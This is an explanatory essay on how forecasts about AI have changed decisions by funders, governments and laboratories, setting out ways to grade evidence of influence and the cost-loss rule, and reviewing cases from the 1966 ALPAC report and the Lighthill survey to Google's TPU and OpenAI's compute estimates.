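# When AI Forecasts Changed Decisions at Laboratories, Funders and Governments

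## How to tell whether a forecast changed a decision

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how much computing power that will take. Researchers, companies and expert committees have published them since the 1960s, and laboratories, funders and governments have sometimes changed their decisions because of them. Clear accounts of how that happened are rare. In one, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave shorter AI timelines as a secondary reason for spending faster on global health. For most claims that a forecast changed a decision, the only evidence is that the decision came after the forecast.

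An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, or *transformative AI*, which causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Writers define both terms differently, so two timelines that seem to conflict may be about different events. A timeline is most useful as a set of probabilities by date (say, 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2035), for reasons shown in the arithmetic below.

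A *capability forecast* fixes a date, or an amount of *compute*, and estimates what AI systems will then be able to do. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, and engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A *conditional forecast* estimates what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects forecasts from experts and from generalists with strong track records, argues in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026) that conditional forecasts are often the most helpful to decision-makers. The comment's example is a forecast of how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

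### Grades of evidence

The best evidence of influence is a *recorded reason*, meaning a document from the time that shows the decision-maker using the forecast. A budget memo that weights a grant's benefits by the probability of AGI before 2035 would qualify, as would the minutes of a board that raised its spending on chips after working through a projection of computing needs. A *stated reason* is weaker evidence. The decision-maker publicly names the forecast as a reason, in the announcement or years later in an interview, and others have to trust the speaker's memory and candour. *Known reading* is weaker still, because the decision-maker or a close adviser certainly read the forecast but left no record of what they did with it. The weakest evidence is *timing only*, where the only link is that the decision came after the forecast.

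Political scientists face the same difficulty when they try to explain a single event. They address it with *process tracing*, which means examining the evidence within one case for signs of what caused what. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies tests of this evidence by whether passing is necessary for a hypothesis to survive and whether it is sufficient to confirm it. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms the hypothesis, while failing only weakens it. Passing a "straw-in-the-wind" test is neither necessary nor sufficient, and passing a "doubly decisive" test is both.

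A forecast can only have influenced a decision that came after it, so timing is a hoop test, which can rule out a claim of influence but cannot establish one. Whether the decision-makers read the forecast is a second hoop test, and a harder one to pass. A record that gives the forecast as a reason for the decision is close to a smoking gun, but the absence of such a record proves little, since few organisations publish their internal memos. How much weight a stated reason deserves depends on what the speaker stood to gain by giving it. An official who admits that an unpopular cut followed from a forecast is more believable than a company founder who cites one while raising money. Collier warns against applying the four types of test rigidly, because the same piece of evidence can count as one type or another depending on what the researcher already knows.

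The 2019 addendum to the article points to later work that uses Bayesian reasoning to replace the boxes with a sliding scale. Under that approach, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the forecast mattered than if it did not. Suppose that 80% of ministers whom a forecast had persuaded would cite it in a press release, as would 60% of ministers who had already made up their minds. A citation would then move even odds that the forecast mattered only to 4 to 3. Suppose also that a spreadsheet with the forecast's probabilities among its inputs would turn up for 30% of the persuaded ministers and 2% of the others. Finding one would move even odds to 15 to 1, although none would turn up for most of the persuaded ministers.

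A decision made two days after a briefing deserves more attention than one made two years after a publication. But AI forecasts now appear so often that almost any decision about AI follows closely on one, so closeness in time is a poorer guide here than it would be for rarer events. Blatter (2012), in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, gives timing a prominent place, using "smoking gun" for evidence that cause and effect were close together in time and place, and "confession" for evidence in which actors reveal their own perceptions and motives. Blatter wants both kinds of evidence to be part of a full account of how events unfolded.

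Confidential influence is hard to rank this way. In a reply to Abramovitch's *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), FRI's chief executive writes that the institute has informed frontier AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems and has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details cannot be public. This may well be true, but the claim comes from the forecaster rather than the decision-maker, and outsiders cannot check it, so without more evidence it ranks no higher than known reading. A commenter on Abramovitch's post similarly objected that saying a forecast informed some policy is not sufficient evidence that it did.

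### Rival explanations

Even a good document doesn't establish the *counterfactual*, what the decision-maker would have done without the forecast. The most common alternative explanation is that the decision-maker already wanted to do the same thing. WT Grant Foundation's *Using Research* classes this under "political uses", where people turn to research after taking a stance on an issue. Researchers can check by looking for signs of the same intention from before the forecast came out, such as a draft budget, a speech or a hiring plan.

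Even when a decision matches a forecast's recommendation, another cause can be enough to explain it, such as a rival's product, a change of government or a sudden inflow of money. If similar organisations that had never seen the forecast, or had rejected it, did much the same thing in the same months, then the forecast was probably not needed for the decision.

Sometimes people also commission a forecast to support a decision. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes Weiss's typology, which separates "instrumental" uses of research, which apply it directly to a decision, from "tactical" uses, which are strategic or symbolic. A forecast that an agency ordered after settling its policy is tactical. It matters who paid for the forecast, when they asked for it, and whether the forecaster had ever given the same client an unwelcome result.

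Weiss's typology also includes "conceptual" use, in which research changes how policymakers think about a problem without settling any one choice. The grades of evidence will undercount this kind of influence because they measure what someone can show. A forecast that slowly persuades a ministry to take AI seriously might matter more than one that shifts a single budget line, but it would leave hardly any trace in the files.

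A forecast may have influenced a decision even if these rival explanations are also true. Collier, in an addendum, credits Zaks with the point that competing explanations can coincide, agree or include each other. Coefficient Giving sped up its spending mainly because it expected more money in future, but its view of AI may also have contributed. A forecast often affects the size or date of a decision whose direction other causes had already fixed, so it is usually better to ask which part of the decision would have been different without the forecast.

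### Consistency, quality and value

Weather forecasters have had a lot of practice at working out when forecasts affect decisions, because people act on their forecasts every day and soon learn the outcome. Allan Murphy, an Oregon State University professor who pioneered the checking of probability forecasts, gave the field its standard vocabulary. His paper *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is the match between what forecasters believe and what they publish. *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what happens. *Value* is the economic or other benefit decision-makers get from using the forecast.

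A forecast's usefulness can differ from its accuracy. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right and helps almost nobody. The guide also describes a model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone drafting a public warning.

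Murphy shows by example that consistency affects both quality and value. Consistency is an obvious worry with AI forecasts, because the head of a laboratory may have reasons to announce an earlier date than he or she believes, and a civil servant may have reasons to announce a later one. Murphy adds that the relation between quality and value is not linear, and that value may not even rise steadily with quality unless one accounts for quality's many aspects. The simplest model of a decision shows why this can happen.

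### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a bad event would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution costing *C* would prevent all of it. If the probability of the event is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Acting is cheaper on average when *pL* exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* exceeds the ratio *C/L*, called the *action threshold*. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model back to Ångström in 1922 and stresses that choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing the particular user's costs and losses. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A fruit grower should therefore often act on a warning that is probably false.

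Suppose a decision-maker can spend 10 to fully prevent a loss of 100, so acting is worthwhile when the risk is above a threshold of 10%. Of 100 cases, half carry a 2% risk and half a 30% risk, but the decision-maker cannot tell which are which and knows only the average, 16%. Since that is above the threshold, the best policy is to act every time, at a total cost of 1,000. If a forecaster can separate the two groups, the decision-maker acts only in the 50 riskier cases, which costs 500. One loss of 100 is expected among the other 50, so the expected total falls to 600.

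A second forecaster is even more accurate and can split the riskier half into 25 cases at 20% and 25 at 40%. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. When the probabilities are right, the expected score for a case is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 30%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.24 at 40%. The finer split lowers the average in the riskier half from 0.21 to 0.20 and improves the score over all 100 cases by 0.005. But 20% and 40% are both above 10%, so the decision-maker acts in the same 50 cases as before and the finer split saves nothing.

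For someone else the second forecaster could be the only one worth having. Give the same forecasts to a user whose precaution costs 30 instead of 10, with the loss still at 100:

| What the user knows | Expected Brier score | Expected cost, threshold 10% | Expected cost, threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 16% average | 0.134 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Which half is at 2% and which at 30% | 0.115 | 600 | 1,600 |
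| Also which of the riskier half are at 20% and 40% | 0.110 | 600 | 1,350 |
| Exactly when the event will occur | 0 | 160 | 480 |

The first forecaster has no value to the user with the higher threshold, who is indifferent between acting and not acting at a 30% risk. The second saves that user 250. Each forecaster therefore helps only one of the two users, although one improves accuracy more than the other.

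The Brier score does measure value in one sense. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), report Murphy's 1966 proof that the Brier skill score equals a forecast's average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The skill score is the improvement over a forecast of the plain average, as a share of the improvement that perfect foresight would bring. It is about 0.15 for the first forecaster above and 0.18 for the second. A weather service with millions of users can reasonably aim for a high average value across them. A laboratory deciding whether to build a data centre has only one threshold, so it learns little from that average.

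The model also gives a reason to state timelines as probabilities. Palmer and Richardson compared a single best forecast of rain with an *ensemble*, a set of many model runs that yields a probability. Users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios would have done better to go by the historical average than by the single forecast. The ensemble had more value than the single forecast at every ratio. "AGI by 2030" is a single forecast, so it can't serve both someone who ought to act at a 5% chance and someone who ought to wait for 80%. Both could use a list of probabilities by date.

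Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, concluded that forecasters could make their work more valuable without any gain in skill, by presenting their inferences to users in a better form.

### Where the rule needs adjusting

Precautions against AI risks seldom prevent the whole loss, so the threshold should be the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If spending 10 prevents only 40 of the 100, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The second forecaster is now of some use to the first user, because 20% and 40% fall on different sides of the threshold. This is also a good reason to believe FRI's chief executive about conditional forecasts. An ordinary forecast gives the probability of the event, but a decision-maker also needs to know how much difference the action would make.

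The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, and Richardson lists among its assumptions that the user cares only about that average and can quantify every consequence. Neither assumption is safe when a government decides once whether to regulate a technology. Even in the worked example, the total loss depends a good deal on luck. Among the fifty cases where no action is taken, each with a 2% chance of loss, there is about a 36% chance of no loss and about a 26% chance of two or more. Stephenson, in a 2025 paper, derives both the expected value and the variance of the total loss, and anyone who could not survive a run of losses would want to know both.

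In the example, the decision-maker acts fifty times on a 30% risk, and on average thirty-five of those precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied a version of the model in which people stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms, and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then be higher than *C/L*. Forecasters who warn of imminent AI breakthroughs year after year also risk being ignored, even if each warning was reasonable when they gave it.

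*What is the true value of forecasts?* objects that the traditional models assume hyperrational users who understand perfectly how good a forecast is. The models therefore provide a benchmark but cannot be used to learn how much value actual users get. Few people who make decisions about AI have ever written down a *C* or an *L*. The rule can still help identify cases where a forecast is unlikely to have changed a decision. A forecast that raises the probability of AGI by some date from 40% to 60% should make no difference to a ministry that would prepare at 5%, or to an electricity company that would build only at 80%. If either changed its plans just afterwards, the rival explanations should be examined more closely.

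### Decisions that a forecast should have changed

The opposite case is a forecast that was available but that nobody acted on. After almost any surprise, you can find someone who predicted it, so a claim that decision-makers ignored a forecast needs a strict test. At a minimum, the forecast must have been made before the decision and been specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "AI will change everything."

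The decision-maker must also have been able to know of the forecast. A published report or a briefing by the organisation's own staff meets this condition, unlike a private bet between two researchers. Availability is a matter of degree, because the forecast that came true was usually one of several. FRI's chief executive observes that most forecasters have so far substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities, so the better forecast was often a minority view, and it is fair to ask what reason an official had to prefer it at the time.

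Next, some useful action must have been within the decision-maker's means. This again depends on *C*, and also on the loss that acting would have prevented. A small agency that correctly foresaw a shortage of advanced chips, but had neither the money to buy them nor the authority to ration them, did not miss a chance to act.

The last condition is that the decision must be judged on the probability, the cost and the likely loss as they looked on the day, without hindsight. In the worked example, where the threshold for acting is 10%, the decision-maker is right to ignore a 2% risk even if the loss then occurs, but is wrong to ignore a 30% risk even if nothing happens, as will be the case seven times in ten. Mistakes of this second kind belong on any fair list of missed decisions, but they are hard to find because people rarely hold inquiries when nothing has gone wrong.

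## Governments that funded and cut AI research on predictions, 1966–1993

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had been paying for research into machine translation for about ten years, mainly because Americans wanted to read Russian science. Opinions differed on how promising machine translation was. The NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on behalf of all three agencies, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

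The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) forecast "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee defined machine translation as a computer turning foreign text into useful English with no human editing. It conceded that a sudden success was possible but thought it "very unlikely", and gave no date or probability. Victor Yngve, a leading researcher at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day but that it was "anybody's guess how soon".

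Much of the report is about what machines could already do. At the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, a computer produced a rough English version of a Russian text and people then corrected it, a step called postediting. The committee set this system against human translators:

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation with postediting | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
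| The Air Force's outside contractors | $33 | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The first two prices are per 1,000 Russian words and the third is per 1,000 English words. The Air Force's own staff translators cost $40, more than machine translation. Hutchins (2014), a historian of machine translation, says the committee found it "twice as expensive" as human translation, but that holds only for the comparison with the Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that sent work to freelancers.

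The committee cited a 1965 reading test by the American Institutes for Research. People who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Postediting cut the comprehension gap from 29% to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

Some of the committee's other evidence was weaker than its conclusions suggest. Seven editors ranked ten translations without knowing where they came from. The five from the Joint Publications Research Service averaged 470 points and the five from the Air Force 300. But the worst of the Air Force's five was a human translator's unedited draft, and without it the Air Force average rises to 355. John Carroll, a committee member, calculated that even the original gap was not statistically significant. In another experiment,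 the four fastest translators all slowed down when they edited machine output, while one of the slower ones sped up from 6.3 to 12.2 words a minute.

The committee also doubted that anyone needed the technology. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The members wrote that their attitude might have been different had there been a pressing need. In effect, they were addressing both terms of the cost-loss rule, the chance of success and the value of success. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the agencies had spent about $20 million on the research over ten years. If machines could have halved the translation bill, they would have saved $65 million over ten years, so another $20 million of research would have paid off only if its chance of success was above about 30%. Including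 private translation raises the bill to $22 million a year and lowers the threshold to about 18%. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, faults the committee for overlooking the wider needs of commerce and industry. Counting those needs would lower the threshold further.

The report still recommended government funding for linguistics as a science and for practical aids to human translators. Before publication, the Academy's reviewers worried that readers would take it as a reason to end computational linguistics as well as machine translation, so Pierce added an estimate that the field deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year. That is more than the agencies spent on machine translation in an average year, even by the committee's count, which totaled $20 million. Hutchins thinks American research received closer to $12 million or $13 million, because the committee's total included computer equipment,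 foreign work and the committee's own costs.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years. But the cut was not entirely sudden. Several projects had closed before the report appeared, while Wayne State University kept one going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), a reporter for *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their funding for four or five years.

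The committee's appendix of grants supports this for some of the sponsors. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, and fell again to $680,000 in 1965. The CIA's direct grants to Georgetown University, once among the largest, ended in 1963. The NSF's listed research grants, however, rose from about $1.0 million in 1962 to $1.2 million in 1963 and $1.5 million in 1964. If the report changed any sponsor's funding decisions, they were most likely the NSF's.

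The safest grade for this case is known reading, since the agencies had commissioned and paid for the advice. The strongest rival explanation is that they were already losing faith in machine translation and wanted a respectable reason to stop funding it. Two committee members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, were former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned. Still, the rise in NSF grants makes it hard to believe that all three sponsors had decided to stop before they received the advice.

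The forecast held up well for at least a decade. R. Ross Macdonald, the director of Georgetown's project, made the main competing public forecast when he told Nelson that "freely usable" machine translation would arrive within four or five years, which it did not. Hutchins's *Machine Translation*, a short history of the field, dates the first operational systems in larger numbers to the 1980s. Research continued in Europe and Japan, but nobody there produced good general-purpose translation by the early 1970s either, which suggests that the committee's prediction did not come true only because it scared off funders.

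However, whether a machine translation was useful depended on who was reading it. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used uncorrected machine translations. An official there told Nelson that the scientists were satisfied, despite the grammar, because the machine was much faster than the human translators available to them.

### Lighthill and the British research council

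A British survey of AI soon used the American verdict as evidence. In 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, approached the applied mathematician James Lighthill about the survey. The council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh University, one of the two main British centres for AI, also wanted an expensive American computer. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by McCarthy, one of the field's founders, describes the survey as meant to help the council decide on such requests.

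Lighthill had no background in AI and spent two months on the survey. He finished in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from researchers, now available together as *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable, if disappointing, progress. Category B was "building robots", in which he included programs that played games or solved puzzles in a toy world. It was supposed to connect the other two and make AI a single subject, and he judged that it was failing.

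Lighthill, a mathematician, wrote that one general cause of the disappointments was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the *combinatorial explosion*. A program searching for a solution has to consider combinations of facts and moves, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. If a theorem-proving program has ten possible moves at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time, so faster hardware would not help much.

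Lighthill's evidence was that the programs that worked avoided this search by using a lot of human knowledge about one narrow problem. His examples included a program that inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, and chess programs that relied on people's judgement of what makes a position good. After twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player. He called machine translation the most notorious disappointment and cited the Academy's 1966 review.

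He forecast that over the next twenty-five years, automation and brain research would each grow closer to their neighbouring fields, and AI would split apart as a single subject. He reported that most people who had studied the work on general problem solving had concluded that highly general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were not realistic in the 20th century. He contrasted this view with predictions that respected scientists had sent him in letters, including an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He proposed comparing past predictions with past performance before believing the new ones.

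Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied that category B had a perfectly clear aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. An overview added to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues records that British AI research continued, contrary to the usual story that Lighthill won this argument and ended its funding. The overview also describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and the research council, lasting almost a decade, with no further attempt at a major programme until 1982.

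The survey contained no costed recommendations. It left decisions on projects to the council's boards, which also had other reports to consider, including a 1972 review by their own computing committee. The published version also omits all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research, which were probably the most useful part for anyone deciding on a grant. But he did predict that category B would lose prestige and that "a diminution of funding will ultimately follow". Because the council had chosen him as its adviser, his prediction may have made that outcome more likely.

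Agar's *What is science for* (2020) draws on Lighthill's papers and weakens the usual story in two ways. It concludes that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so his view of category B did not rest only on the evidence about AI. It also concludes that the council gave the apparently independent report a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) goes a little further and calls it "quite a strong steer" about what the report was expected to find.

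Lighthill's later letters, which Agar quotes, suggest that the main change at Edinburgh was in who ran the work. In a 1982 letter to the head of the research council, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university reorganised and moved Donald Michie, the combative founder of its machine intelligence group, "to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own record and may have exaggerated, but his account fits badly with the idea that he had shut the field down.

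Here again the funder is known to have read the report, but the council had hinted at the answer it wanted, which makes this weaker evidence than ALPAC that a forecast changed a decision. The council may have wanted the report to shield it from criticism, which is a "tactical" use of research in Weiss's typology. The report probably affected how far confidence fell, and gave Edinburgh an occasion to settle a quarrel. There is much less reason to think the council would have backed a large AI programme without it.

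The forecast was fairly accurate for the period it covered. Nobody built a general-purpose intelligence by 2000, and AI did break up into specialised fields for much of the 1980s and 1990s. He was wrong about some narrower things, such as machine recognition of handwriting, which looked "completely out of reach" to him in 1972. By the late 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so the general learning systems that came later do not count against him.

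### The Fifth Generation and the Alvey Programme

British funding for AI returned ten years after Lighthill's survey, due in good part to a forecast from Japan. In October 1981, a committee working for Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at an international conference in Tokyo. The ministry opened an institute in 1982 to build them over ten years.

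The planners wanted computers that would reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. They aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, at least a thousand times the speed of existing machines. They also described a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would be 90% accurate, with people handling the rest. The planners attached no probabilities to these targets, but foreign governments and journalists tended to read them as predictions because Japanese industry had recently met ambitious targets in cars and memory chips.

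British officials and industrialists who had attended the Tokyo conference pressed for a response to the Japanese project. The government appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, which reported in 1982, and ministers approved the Alvey Programme in 1983. It was to spend £350 million over five years, about £200 million of it public money. The committee said the Japanese project had prompted its work.

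The committee had, however, mostly expressed a fear about trade. It worried about both Japan and the likely American reply, and the danger to a British computer company was much the same whether or not a machine ever reasoned like a person. The programme's division of work also suggests that trade was the main concern. AI, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", was one of four main areas. The others were advanced chips, software engineering and the design of interfaces between people and computers, all of which would have been useful even if the Japanese had failed completely.

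A forecast about AI did affect the AI part of the Alvey programme. A research council meeting in September 1982 planned what became Alvey's work on knowledge-based systems, according to the overview in Lighthill and colleagues. The next month Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a report on British AI that recommended, as Agar notes, a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Needham had said in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. That was consistent with the 1982 recommendation, because Lighthill had always favoured AI that served a practical purpose, and by 1982 companies were beginning to sell *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. The expectation that AI would be useful for such problems was modest and fairly accurate, but it had been around for some time, and a programme that included this work received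 £350 million only because of the fear of Japan.

By 1992 the Japanese institute had built parallel computers that reached roughly the lower end of its speed target. It had not produced the translation and conversation systems whose promise had made the project famous, and manufacturers had little use for its specialised machines because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. The press judged the project against its 1981 goals and treated it as a standard example of failure. Britain's government had by then declined to pay for a successor to Alvey on the same scale. Although mostly wrong, the Japanese forecast had affected more British spending than Lighthill's mostly correct one.

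### DARPA's Strategic Computing plan

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, led the American response to Japan's project. Its October 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, proposed spending about $600 million over five years, and DARPA's leaders cited the Japanese project when they argued for the plan in Congress. The plan was more specific than Japan's about what would be achieved and when. DARPA promised three military applications and scheduled demonstrations of them, on the theory that work on difficult applications would advance the underlying research.

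The first was an autonomous land vehicle. In 1985 it was to follow a 20-kilometre paved route at up to 10 kilometres an hour, and in 1986 it was to follow the route at 20 kilometres an hour while avoiding obstacles. In 1987 it was to plan and drive a 10-kilometre route across open desert. The second, the Pilot's Associate, was a set of expert systems that would help a fighter pilot monitor the aircraft, assess threats and revise plans. The third was battle management for the Navy, in which programs would help commanders track their forces and choose between courses of action.

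The evidence that the forecast influenced the decision to spend is strong, because the forecast was part of the funding document and is therefore a recorded reason. However, the people who wrote the plan were also asking for the money, which makes it hard to apply Murphy's test of consistency, whether forecasters publish what they believe, to their schedule.

The vehicle missed its first milestone by a wide margin. In May 1985 it drove about one kilometre at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. By 1987 it had reached about 20 kilometres an hour on a road, a year late, but its cross-country runs covered hundreds of metres instead of the planned ten kilometres. Contractors showed versions of the Pilot's Associate in simulators, but it never became standard equipment in a fighter. Battle management did better, and staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii used one of its programs to work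 out which ships could replace one that had dropped out of service.

In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that AI was ready for such large investments, took charge of DARPA's computing office. He cut AI funding heavily and moved money towards parallel computers, and DARPA ended the land vehicle programme soon afterwards. By 1993 Strategic Computing had become part of a broader high-performance computing effort. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost over the decade at about $1 billion.

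There is only partial evidence that missed milestones ended the vehicle project. Schwartz's stated objection was to the state of the field as a whole, and Congress was tightening DARPA's budget to reduce the federal deficit. The vehicle was also getting faster every year, and on speed alone it was not far behind schedule when DARPA abandoned it. Without the schedule, a machine that could steer itself along a road at 20 kilometres an hour in 1987 might well have been considered a remarkable success. The target dates had helped to win the funding, but they also gave sceptics an easy way to show that the programme had fallen short. The Navy's planning program was less open to this criticism because its users in Hawaii could judge it by whether it saved them work.

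## Laboratories that reorganised around forecasts of computing needs, 2013–2023

The forecasts behind the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing were about what machines would be able to do. In 2013 engineers at Google assumed that machines could recognise speech and estimated how many computers they would need if people used speech recognition a lot. Similar estimates later helped to change OpenAI's legal form and how laboratories plan their largest training runs.

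### Google's voice-search projection

Google had been discussing special-purpose chips for its data centres since 2006 but had kept deciding against them, because the few programs that could use them could run almost free on idle machines. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google reconsidered in 2013 because of a projection about voice search. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, and *deep neural networks* (programs that learn from data by adjusting millions of numerical weights) recognised the speech, Google's data centres would have to double, which would be very expensive with ordinary processors.

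Google presumably multiplied the number of users by their minutes of speech and the computing needed per minute, then compared the result with its existing capacity. By the paper's figure, each daily minute per user would have taken up about a third of the existing fleet, so even one minute a day would have been a serious expense. In its slides for a talk on the chip, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google estimated the need at two to three times the whole fleet. If that means the total need rather than the additional need, the lower end agrees with the paper.

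Google responded with a high-priority project to design a chip for *inference*, which means running networks that are already trained. For training, it bought graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The new chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), was meant to deliver ten times as much inference as GPUs for the same money, and Google had it working in data centres 15 months after the project began.

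The projection was a scenario with no probability attached, but Google hardly needed one. If, for illustration, the chips cost a twentieth as much as a second fleet and would save nine tenths of its cost, building them would be worthwhile at any probability of the demand appearing above about 6%.

The voice projection is the reason Jouppi and colleagues gave four years later, when describing their own project. It is fairly believable, because they also admit to deciding against a chip for seven years. The main rival explanation is that neural networks were improving quickly at many tasks, including speech recognition, where they had cut word errors by 30%, the biggest gain in twenty years. The slides describe preparing for a "success-disaster" of new applications in general, with voice as the example. Without the voice projection, Google would probably still have built a chip, but later.

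The chip was a success, running on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary processors of its day. It is less clear that voice search used most of its capacity. Jouppi and colleagues' breakdown of the chip's work in July 2016 lists search ranking, translation and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, among other applications. It does not name speech, which may be among the applications left unidentified. If the forecast about voice search was wrong, the mistake would have done Google little harm, because the designers had made the chip flexible enough to run networks that did not exist in 2013.

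### OpenAI's estimate of what AGI would cost

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Elon Musk, who became co-chair, urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless. Computing power did not yet seem to be the main constraint. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that large computing clusters were well worth having but played "a less important role" than good ideas.

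*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a post from March 2024, dates the change of mind to early 2017. The founders "began calculating how much compute an AGI might plausibly require" and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. The post doesn't show their calculations, and Musk was suing OpenAI by the time it was published, so the emails from 2017 are better evidence. OpenAI (2024) published many of them that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

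In June 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, which kept improving as it got more machines. Sutskever wrote to Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was "not a constraint".

A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer argument, headed "The business of building AGI". He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because people lose track of longer experiments. Hardware speed therefore limited what anyone could discover. He expected that speed to rise tenfold every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he wrote, an overnight experiment might use enough compute for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given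 the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments.

Sutskever argued that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but he saw reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

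A non-profit could have paid for 5,000 GPUs, but the later years would have been difficult to fund. If spending started at $18 million and tripled annually, it would total $6.6 billion over six years, within Sutskever's limit, with $4.4 billion of that in the sixth year. His total is therefore compatible with the "billions of dollars per year" in the 2024 account, though he gave no annual figure beyond the first. The clearest statement from the time that billions would be needed each year is in an email from Musk in December 2018.

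The day after Sutskever's email, Brockman met Musk and reported in a text message that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which he did not list. On 21 July Brockman proposed starting a for-profit company for AI research and hardware in 2018. In September Musk had a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared social purpose) registered, but the talks collapsed within days because the others would not give him control. Musk left in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, governed by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but limited their returns.

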